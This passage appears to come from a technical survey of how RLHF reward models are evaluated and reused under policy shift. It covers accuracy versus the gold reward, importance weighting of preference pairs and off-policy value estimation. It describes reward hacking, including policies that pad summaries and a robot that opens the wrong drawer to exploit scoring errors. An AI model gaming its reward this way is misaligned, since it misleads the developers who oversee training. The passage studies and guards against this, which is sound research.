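A tester can separate the two causes by comparing pairs with the same gap in true reward. In the normal example, the reward model correctly ranks 64% of pairs with a gap of 0.5, 76% with a gap of 1, and 92% with a gap of 2. These percentages depend only on the size of the errors, so they stay the same when the variance of the true rewards falls to a quarter of its original value, even though the share of pairs with a gap above 1 falls from 48% to 16%. If accuracy at a given gap also falls, the policy has moved to answers where the reward model errs more.

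This comparison requires the true rewards of the new answers. A gold reward model supplies them, but a single human label shows only which answer won, not by how much. Labels are also less reliable for close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the better of two answers that differ by 0.5 in true reward only 62% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would agree with just 62% of those labels. The accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether the fall toward 50% that Ono and colleagues measured on summaries came from new errors, more similar summaries, or both.

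When each answer is either right or wrong, testers often use the AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. It only compares correct answers with incorrect ones, so a change in the share of correct answers does not by itself affect it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports an AUROC of 0.956 on a policy's own answers as they changed during training, so in that case the ranking held up as well as the average reward did.

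### A different best fit for each policy

The policy that wrote the training answers also affects which reward model a developer gets. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show why for the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate against the policy's answers equal its actual average win rate. An answer's score therefore depends on which answers it was usually compared with.

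Suppose three people judge three summaries of one post. One ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce the majority's preferences. Now suppose we train a reward model on unlimited pairs from two policies, and one of the three people, chosen at random, judges each pair.

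| Policy's shares of A, B and C | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 53% | 47% | 50% | A, C, B |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 38% | 62% | 50% | B, C, A |

Under the policy that mostly writes C, summary B gets a high score because it usually beats C. The resulting reward model ranks B above A, although two thirds of people prefer A. More labels would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

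Munos and colleagues prove that if the reward model that best fits one policy mispredicts how often people prefer answer y to answer z, some other policy has a different best fit. Under the first policy, the model's errors on y's comparisons cancel out, so it predicts y's average win rate correctly. A second policy halves the probability of every answer except z and gives the rest to z. The comparison with z now counts for more in y's average win rate, so the errors no longer cancel. The old scores therefore predict the wrong average for y, and the best fit must change.

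The same problem can arise when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model if the network is too simple to represent the rewards. In Ackermann and colleagues' example of points on a plane, the network had one hidden layer of four units, too few to reproduce a surface with many peaks and dips. It could fit the surface where the old policy's points lay or where the new policy's points lay, but not both. Their formal argument compares the best fit to the old policy's pairs with the best fit to the new policy's pairs. The first cannot have a lower expected loss on the new pairs, because the second is by definition the best fit to them.

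That inequality alone proves little, since the two losses could be equal. The argument also requires misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. If one setting did, it would be the best fit to the data from every policy that gives each answer some probability, so enough labels from the old policy would yield a reward model that works for the new one.

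The number of labels needed could still be very large. If the old policy writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 times, 100,000 labeled pairs will contain only about 20 such answers. If a new policy writes them constantly, the reward model would be scoring it based on about 20 examples. More labels of the same kind would slowly fix this, unless the reward model is misspecified, in which case the developer has to change the data, the weights on the data or the reward model itself.

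Munos and colleagues favor changing the model. Their preference model takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer, so it can represent circular majorities like the one above. They say that what it learns essentially does not depend on the policy that wrote the data. This holds if the network can fit people's preferences for all pairs, but a network that is too small would still fit some pairs at the expense of others. The theory shows that a misspecified model's best fit depends on which policy wrote the data, but not how much it varies for a large language model.

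### Does accuracy predict the optimized policy?

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy mainly to choose one that will produce a good policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues first asked whether accuracy serves this purpose. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs.

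For each combination they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench. They also optimized a policy against the proxy and recorded how much the gold score rose, as a share of the rise from optimizing the gold model directly. They did this with best-of-n sampling at n = 1,280 and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty. The Spearman (rank) correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Higher accuracy tended to go with a larger share, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

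If it matters so much which policy wrote the test answers, answers from the model the developer plans to optimize should make a better test. Wen and colleagues tried this by replacing RewardBench's answers with answers from a single model.

| Source of the test answers | Correlation for best-of-n | Correlation for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, the model they optimized | 0.64 | 0.65 |
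| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The optimized model's own answers gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n sampling. The advantage for PPO was small, and the correlations typically moved by 0.03 to 0.05 when Wen and colleagues drew new sets of test answers. Their separate comparison of penalty strengths also gave a correlation of 0.48 for the same ten reward models under PPO, again without a penalty, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

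This result counts against the simple advice to test a reward model on "the policy's own answers". But those answers came from Llama 3 8B before optimization. The experiment did not test the reward model on answers from the policy that PPO produces, where its accuracy can differ.

The quality of the answers made a clearer difference. Wen and colleagues ranked several answers to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs matched a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n sampling, and a top answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy writes mostly good answers and the reward model has to rank those correctly. Best-of-1,280 sampling, by comparison, stays within about 6.2 nats of the original policy. On this reading, a useful test contains answers as good as those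 the optimized policy will write, whichever model wrote them.

How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the test prompts. For best-of-n sampling on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy in each of the other four categories correlated at 0.34 or less. PPO did not show this pattern, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others.

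Randomly flipped labels only partly resemble real errors, because they weaken a reward model's signal without giving it a consistent preference for something like padding. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different amounts of data, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling less well, possibly because the reward models had such similar accuracy. Such range restriction affects comparisons between reward models just as it affects comparisons between answers.

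Wen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy predicts overoptimization. It should if rewards and errors are normally distributed, because k, the share of the scores' variance that comes from true reward, then equals ρ². An accuracy of 75% would imply k = ½, and a developer could use that value to shrink a winning score. They wrote the relationship as an integral, which the arcsine formula above solves exactly, and compared it with their reward models. Some were far from the predicted curve. The gold score hardly fell with one gold model as optimization continued, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. A developer who inferred k from accuracy alone could therefore be badly wrong.

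### High benchmark scores and poor training results

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, which is higher than Wen and colleagues' figure. The 113 models had a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, and best-of-n sampling is a mild test because the policy stays fixed.

Malik and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained directly on preference pairs. The benchmark score helped predict the result only at the low end of its range.

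The exceptions were reward models that started from a different version of the base model than the policy did, such as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama instead of Tulu, and those trained on different prompts from the ones used in PPO. Both kinds did much worse, especially those with a different starting model. Models with high benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. The drop persisted when Malik and colleagues changed the KL penalty, and other benchmarks were similarly poor at predicting PPO results.

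Malik and colleagues attribute this to the difference between on-policy and off-policy data. Their explanation fits the argument that accuracy depends on the policy, since the benchmark's answers come from 20 models as well as human writers. But the PPO results do not show whether the failed reward models were less accurate on Tulu's answers or gave a poor training signal for some other reason.

Each PPO score is also that of the best checkpoint from a set of runs with several training settings. This hides overoptimization, because two reward models can look equally good even if the policy trained against one later collapses and the other policy does not. It may be one reason why decent and good reward models gave such similar results. If the checkpoints were chosen using the same task scores that were reported, the winner's curse inflates those scores a little.

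### Errors that training ignores

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that many wrong rankings have no effect on training. In the simplest version of its theory, reinforcement learning changes the logit of each answer (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

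Training lowers the probability of any answer that scores below the policy's average, whatever its rank among other low-scoring answers. Suppose the average is 0, and the reward model gives −1 to the better of two answers and −0.5 to the worse one. The ranking is wrong, but training still makes both answers less likely. In this theory, the average score only rises during training, so an answer that starts below it stays below it.

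The paper proposes a "harm-aware" accuracy that does not penalize such errors. A pair counts as correct if the worse answer scores below either the better answer or the policy's average score. The measure depends on the policy by design, because the same pair of scores can be harmful for a policy with a low average and harmless for one with a high average.

Some reward model errors speed up learning. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer had 0.8, and all others had −1. When the policy started out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, it moved to the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the mediocre answer was given a false reward of −1, which ordinary accuracy would count as an error, the policy moved directly to the best answer.

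To test the measure, the researchers trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and scored the results with a separate gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the improvement than ordinary accuracy. But in the main experiments, the correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy, and in some settings it was negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.29 when there is no real relationship, so any single comparison is weak evidence. However, harm-aware accuracy also tended to have the higher correlation with other prompts and another gold model.

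Giving more weight to test answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. This result, like Wen and colleagues' experiment, suggests that matching the test answers to the starting policy is not enough. The correlations are also well below Wen and colleagues' 0.61 for PPO. The 13 reward models differed in many ways besides the amount of noise in their labels, so these lower correlations are probably closer to what a developer would find when choosing among public reward models.

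### When accuracy and success both look good

Work on robots shows how an average over a policy's failures can hide the failure that training will increase. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score a robot's actions from camera images and a written instruction. In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training against the reward model, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Most other attempts achieved little.

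On these attempts, a reward model called Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 for separating successes from failures. For separating successes from wrong-drawer failures alone, its AUROC was 0.539, barely above chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, here about 17%. The AUROC against other failures works out to about 0.91. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

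Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A developer who checked Robometer's AUROC before training and the robot's success rate afterwards would have seen no sign of the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

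After training, wrong-drawer failures made up about 34% of all failures. If the two component figures stayed the same, this shift would also lower the overall AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.78, only because the policy now made more of the mistakes that Robometer could not recognize.

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because both scored well above the policy's average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. If we ignore score differences within each kind of outcome, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5 gives a rise in successes from 17% to 30% and in wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Scoring wrong-drawer failures below successes is not enough to prevent their rise, because they must score below the attempts they would replace.

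Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. The initial policy makes a few hundred attempts, and researchers label the outcomes, score the attempts, and see whether a given kind of failure scores above the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and it chose a cube by position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one.

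In all nine main comparisons, the check correctly predicted whether the reward model would increase the failure, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In the one cube arrangement it flagged under ordinary Robometer scores, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The pattern also held on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer and were 10.0% after training on the completion record.

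Luo and colleagues also found a label-free fix for simulated training. They put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again, and scored the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit, and training no longer increased such failures beyond their level under the completion record.

The check is exact only for weak optimization. Strong optimization mostly selects the outcomes with the very highest scores, even if outcomes of that kind have an unremarkable average score. Someone must also name the kind of failure in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the wrong drawer, but the company would have to suspect padding before it could label padded summaries and compare their scores with the rest.

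## Reweighting old preference data to match a new policy

When a policy changes, its developer may still have thousands of labeled pairs of answers from the old policy, which importance weights offer a way to reuse. In the earlier example, weighting the company's old summaries, on which accuracy was 82%, gave an estimate of 62% on new ones without any new labels. But that example treated each pair as a single item, either plain or padded. Real pairs contain two separately written answers, which makes the weights more extreme.

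### The weight of a preference pair

Suppose a policy independently writes answers a and b to the same prompt, and a person prefers a. The probability of this labeled pair is

P(prompt) × π(a) × π(b) × P(a person prefers a to b),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy writes a for that prompt. The weight is this probability under the new policy divided by the same probability under the old one. If the prompts and the people's preferences are unchanged, those terms cancel, which leaves

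w = (π_new(a) ÷ π_old(a)) × (π_new(b) ÷ π_old(b)).

Canceling the preference term assumes that people judge two given answers the same way whichever policy wrote them. This could be false if labelers grow tired of padding after seeing a lot of it, or if the company has changed its labeling instructions. Reweighting can't correct for this, because the old labels don't record the new preferences. If the mix of prompts has changed, the weight must also include the ratio of the prompt's new probability to its old one.

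The developer also needs each answer's probability under the policy that wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method, since it rules out preference data from unknown models. They also criticize an existing method for weighting pairs by the new policy's probabilities alone, which is correct only if the old policy gave every answer the same probability.

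In the company's case, suppose people labeled 1,000 pairs from the old policy, which pads 20% of its summaries. The new policy pads 70%.

| | Plain pairs | Mixed pairs | Padded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the old data | 640 | 320 | 40 |
| Correct rankings by the reward model | 576 | 64 | 20 |
| Weight of each pair | 0.14 | 1.31 | 12.25 |
| Correct rankings after weighting | 81 | 84 | 245 |

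The reward model's accuracy is 66% without weights and 41% (410 out of 1,000) with them. The weighted figure is its true accuracy on the new policy's pairs.

The same weights can be used to retrain the reward model. Its usual training loss for a pair is −log of the probability it gives to the person's choice. Multiplying each old pair's loss by its weight w makes the average loss an estimate of what it would be on pairs from the new policy, so minimizing it aims for the best fit to the new policy's answers. This helps mainly when the reward model is misspecified.

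### How much of the data remains useful

The 40 padded pairs carry 49% of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on a few labels. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 152, which gives the weighted estimate a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The company could get the same precision by labeling about 150 random pairs from the new policy.

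For best-of-n sampling, the weight of a single answer is exactly n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of the old policy's answers with a lower score. F is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), and the effective sample size is (2n − 1)/n² of the data. If both answers in a pair are best-of-n winners, this fraction is squared.

| n | Single answers | Pairs | Effective pairs out of 10,000 |
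|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 19% | 1,914 |
| 16 | 12% | 1.5% | 147 |
| 64 | 3.1% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.006% | 0.6 |

If the new policy is best-of-256 sampling from the original policy, 10,000 old pairs will probably not include any that are typical of the new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 4.55 nats, and reinforcement learning often moves a policy much further from the original.

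Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, in general, accurate estimates require about e^L samples from the old distribution, where L is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one in nats. An answer typical of the new policy has a log weight of about L, so the old policy is about e^L times less likely to write it than the new policy is. With far fewer than e^L samples from the old policy, the data will probably contain no such answers.

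Reweighting to a policy 20 nats away requires about e^20, or 485 million, answers. A pair has two answers, so its divergence is 40 nats and the requirement rises to about 2 × 10^17 pairs. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 labeled pairs, or about e^12.5, which by this rule is enough only for a policy up to about 6 nats away.

The rule gives an order of magnitude, and its precision depends on how tightly the log weights cluster around their average. It can also call for far less data than the effective sample size does. Suppose we use sets of 100 fair coin flips to estimate something about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats, so the rule gives about 3,700 sets. The average squared weight is 2.8 million, so it would take that many sets to get an effective sample size of one. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, squaring lets rare, very large weights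 dominate, while taking logs dampens them. For best-of-16 sampling the two measures nearly agree, at 6.3 and 8.3. At 20 nats, reweighting would need an unrealistic amount of data by either measure.

### Overlap on paper

Language models always meet the formal condition for importance weighting. But if the old policy produces an answer with probability e^−100, its data will never contain that answer, so there will be no sample to weight by e^100.

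Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, distinguish formal overlap from useful coverage. For an ordinary, unweighted reward model, they prove that the error in the new policy's average reward is at most

√(average squared weight) × (root-mean-square error on the old policy's answers).

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error on old answers is 0.1, the bound is 0.29 for best-of-16 sampling. For best-of-256 it is 1.13, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but a developer couldn't know that from the old data.

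The weights in a sample can also hide the problem. Suppose the new policy gives half its probability to one answer that fools the reward model and spreads the rest as the old policy did, and the old policy writes that answer once in a million times. The answer will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 1,000 old answers. Every answer in the sample then has a weight of ½, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000 and the estimated variance is low. The only warning is that the weights average ½ instead of the expected 1.

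Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a low estimated variance is never reliable evidence of convergence. They recommend checking that the largest weight is a small share of the total, say below 1%, but they describe a case like the one above in which this check also fails to detect non-convergence.

### Taming the weights

Practitioners often accept some bias in exchange for less variable estimates. They have four common ways to do this.

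- Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit.
- Self-normalizing divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples.
- Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1.
- Relative weighting replaces w with w ÷ (α + (1 − α)w), which can't exceed 1/(1 − α).

The table applies them to the company's 1,000 pairs. Every row also uses self-normalizing.

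| Weights | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 1,000 |
| Full | 41% | 152 |
| Clipped at 5 | 37% | 322 |
| Relative, α = 0.9 | 39% | 291 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 48% | 557 |
| Flattened, η = 0.001 | 66% | 1,000 |

Clipping undercounts the answers the new policy favors most. Here it cuts the weight of padded pairs, half of which the reward model ranks correctly, so mixed pairs get too much weight and the estimate falls below the true 41%. Relative weighting has a similar effect. Flattening pulls the estimate back toward the old policy's 66%, and with η = 0.001 the estimate stays close to that figure.

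More data doesn't shrink any of these biases unless the developer also relaxes the limit. Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about clipping the log ratios in a KL penalty. Developers therefore have to find the best limit by trial and error. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) tested several limits for training a retrieval system. Higher limits kept more of the correction but made training noisier, and clipping the weights at 0.5 gave the best balance.

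The bias from self-normalizing disappears with enough data, but before that the estimate can be badly wrong while appearing certain. Suppose a new policy is 20 nats from the old one, and the developer has e^10, or about 22,000, old answers and wants to estimate the share of the new policy's answers with a log weight of 15 or less. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem implies that the self-normalized estimate will be exactly 100% at least 99.3% of the time, even if the true share is close to zero, because the sample will contain no answers with a higher log weight. The weights in such a sample average much less than 1, which is a warning sign, but dividing by their sum removes it.

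### When training ignores the weights

Even accurate weights may have little effect on a large neural network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data this effect had vanished. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed on 78%. A language model trained to recognize paraphrases behaved similarly.

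A small network can't fit every training label, so the weights determine where it makes errors. They can lose this influence when a network is able to fit every label. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a theoretical account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Stopping early or penalizing large parameters preserves some of the weights' influence, but the strength of the correction then depends on settings that have nothing to do with the policies. Developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data, so the weights may still matter there, but Byrd and Lipton didn't test reward models.

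### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues built a training method around pair weights. People, or a gold model standing in for them, label pairs from the starting policy once. Each round then has three steps:

1. Compute every pair's weight for the current policy and train a reward model on the weighted pairs. In the first round all weights are 1.
2. Train the policy against that reward model for 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty that measures distance from the policy at the start of the round.
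3. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts the reward an answer will earn.

The method needs no new labels. Three rounds with a 1-billion-parameter model took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training.

They prove that with N labeled pairs, the weighted reward model's expected loss on the new policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W × R + W × C × √((2/N) × ln(2/δ)),

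with probability at least 1 − δ. W is the largest possible weight and C the largest possible loss. R measures how well the reward model could fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. Keeping the second term constant requires W² times as many labels, which for the company's largest weight of 12.25 means 150 times as many. With Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 pairs and 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds C once W passes about 195. Beyond that, the bound no longer guarantees anything. A single pair with a log weight of 5.3 is enough to reach that point.

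In the example of points on a plane, which used full weights, reweighting made the small network more accurate around the new policy's points. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible one, while standard training stalled.

The language model experiments used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. It labeled the training pairs, always choosing the answer it scored higher, and later compared the trained policies' outputs with reference answers to produce the win rates in the table. The standard method was PPO for every model except Pythia 6.9B, which used GRPO, a related algorithm.

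| Model and task | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeler and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The first row averages three random seeds, and the other rows each use one.

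### How much did the weights contribute?

In the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power η = 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into e^0.1, or about 1.1. They also used relative weights with α = 0.9, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening. By their formula, no pair's weight could exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.0023. Pairs that the new policy was unlikely to write could have their weights changed more, but even a ratio of e^−100 reduces a pair's weight by only about 10%.

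They suggest that this exponent roughly averages the ratios over an answer's tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). But averaging over one of their 106-token chat answers would require an exponent of about 0.009.

If the weights were responsible for the gains, their strength should matter. In two-round tests on summaries, it had no clear effect:

| η | Ratio of e^100 becomes | Win rate |
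|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

These runs used flattening alone. Adding relative weights at η = 0.001 gave 74.4%, and standard PPO gave 64.4%.

The method also changes the KL penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues tested that change separately with one seed. Standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting only the optimizer and value network gave 60.0%. Keeping the original reward model but measuring the KL penalty from the more recent policy gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

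The new KL reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three rounds, leaving 4.2 points for everything else. After two rounds, the remainder is only 1.1 points. In the main experiment, win rates for the same model had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points across seeds, so a 4.2-point gap between two single runs could be partly chance.

Some of the remaining gain may come from retraining the reward model rather than from the weights. A second reward model trained on the same pairs can make slightly different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first one loses part of its advantage. Retraining the reward model without weights would show how much the weights add, but the paper reports no such run.

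*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the lead author's next paper, adds evidence that the KL reference matters. It used the same summarization task and gold model but neither reweighted the data nor retrained the reward model. With GRPO, periodically resetting the KL reference raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two other models also gained, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B stayed at about 82%. Qwen had reached 89.6% with the full 2025 method, so retraining or weighting may have helped it, but the 89.6% comes from a single run.

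The 2026 paper also suggests why resets might help. Between resets, the fixed reward model's loss on the policy's current answers rose and then fell. Continued training seems to have moved the policy toward answers the reward model scored more accurately. In theory, two rounds with a penalty of β have the same best policy as one round with β/2. But weakening the penalty alone didn't match the resets in practice, so the benefit probably depends on the path training takes.

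These results suggest that most of the improvement on summaries came from the resets and little came from the nearly uniform weights. The theory of importance weighting is still correct, but these language experiments barely tested it.

### Buying fresh labels

If the company labels the new policy's own outputs instead, it needs no weights, and about 150 new labels give the same precision as its 1,000 reweighted ones. Reweighting saves the most labels when the new policy is close to the old one, which is also when the old data are least misleading.

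Old labels can also be combined with fresh ones. If half the labeled pairs come from the new policy, the correct weight is the pair's probability under the new policy divided by its average probability under the two policies, which can't exceed 2. If a tenth come from the new policy, the average is weighted to match and the limit is 10. These are the relative weights from before, with α as the share of old pairs. They are biased when all the pairs are old, but unbiased when the data are a mixture in these proportions.

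In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tried to get more from a small number of fresh labels. Their method repeatedly samples pairs of answers from the current policy, and a discriminator (in most runs a reward model) chooses the better answer in each pair for policy training. At intervals, a gold labeler judges some of the pairs, and both the discriminator and the policy learn from those labels.

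The main tests of this method used four artificial tasks with known rewards, such as using as many words as possible from a fixed list. A reward model trained on 50,000 old pairs became less accurate on most tasks as the policy changed, and its accuracy sometimes fell to about 50%. The updated discriminator stayed much more accurate with 1,600 starting labels and 1,000 to 4,000 fresh ones. On the word-list task, the method needed about 100 fresh labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy learned only from gold labels, but its advantage on arithmetic was unclear.

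For realistic chat requests, 500 GPT-4 labels cost $60 per run. The policy earned higher rewards from the labeler than the alternatives did, but results on a separate chat benchmark were mixed. With GPT-4 as the labeler, the method scored 8.3%, compared with 6.4% for training on gold labels alone. With a reward model as the labeler, it scored 6.3%, compared with 10.4% for training against a fixed reward model.

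In most tasks, Singhal and colleagues labeled the pairs whose discriminator scores differed least. This may make training more efficient, but the chosen pairs are harder than average, so the discriminator's accuracy on them would understate its accuracy on the policy's outputs. A developer who wants to measure accuracy should set aside a random sample.

Labels generated by a model are cheaper but riskier. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten answers per prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. The method did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons. The most common answer isn't necessarily the best one, especially if the policy has learned to pad its answers.

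### Using unlabeled outputs

Domain adaptation uses labeled data from one setting and unlabeled data from another. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) proposed a version called DIAL. DIAL trains a reward model on the labeled pairs while making the model's internal representations of the labeled and unlabeled answers as similar as possible. A second network, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike an importance weight, this distance remains useful when the sets don't overlap.

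Their theorem bounds the error in the new setting by

error in the old setting + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar answers. For the bound to be useful, similar answers must also deserve similar verdicts in both settings, which unlabeled data can't confirm.

DIAL improved accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test answers in Korean, Thai or Chinese. With only ten labeled safety examples and 130,000 unlabeled ones, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. Moving from short arguments to long essays was harder. The rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.51 to 0.56, and two simpler methods did about as well. Training on labeled essays gave 0.86.

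None of these tests involved a policy optimized against the reward model, and in that setting the method could backfire. Suppose the company trains DIAL on its labeled old summaries, 20% of them padded, and unlabeled new ones, 70% of them padded. The two sets of representations can match fully only if the model represents many padded summaries as if they were plain. The reward model would then lose the distinction it needs to stop overrating padding.

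## Estimating the value of a policy or version chosen from many

To decide which policy to release, the company needs each candidate's *value*, the average true reward of its outputs. A summary's true reward is 1 if the reader found it useful and 0 if not. The company has readers' verdicts on 1,000 summaries from the old policy, which pads 20% of its summaries. It wants to estimate the value of the new policy, which pads 70%, before any reader sees its summaries.

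### Three estimators

The company also has a predictor, a model that estimates the chance that a reader will find a given summary useful. Its estimates are accurate for plain summaries but far too high for padded ones.

| | Plain | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Logged summaries | 800 | 200 |
| Useful to the reader | 560 (70%) | 80 (40%) |
| Predicted chance of being useful | 70% | 90% |
| Importance weight w | 0.375 | 3.5 |

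There are three standard ways to estimate the new policy's value from these figures:

- plug-in = average predicted reward of the new policy's outputs
- inverse probability weighting = average of w × actual reward over the logged outputs
- doubly robust = plug-in + average of w × (actual reward − predicted reward) over the logged outputs

The plug-in estimate, which uses the same model-based evaluation that produced false gains in the refugee simulation, is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 90% = 84%. Inverse probability weighting, also called importance weighting, gives (0.375 × 560 + 3.5 × 80) ÷ 1,000 = 49%, which is the new policy's true value. The old policy's value is 64%, so a company that trusted the plug-in estimate would expect a large improvement and release a worse policy.

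The doubly robust estimator starts from the same wrong 84% and corrects it. The predictor predicts that readers would find 180 of the 200 logged padded summaries useful, but they found only 80 useful. Weighting this shortfall of 100 by 3.5 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of −35 percentage points. The plain summaries need no correction, so the estimate is 84 − 35 = 49%.

The estimator also works when the predictions are right and the weights are wrong. If the company mistakenly gave every summary a weight of 1, inverse probability weighting would return the old policy's 64%. With an accurate predictor, the doubly robust estimate would still be 49%, because there would be no average error to correct. If the predictions and weights are both wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. The overrating predictor and weights of 1 together give 74%.

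Inverse probability weighting already gives 49% here, so we would add a predictor to make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 logged summaries, the standard error is 2.9 points for inverse probability weighting and 2.5 for the doubly robust estimator with an accurate predictor. The overrating predictor raises the doubly robust standard error to 3.3 points, so a bad predictor makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

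### Best-of-n weights from score ranks

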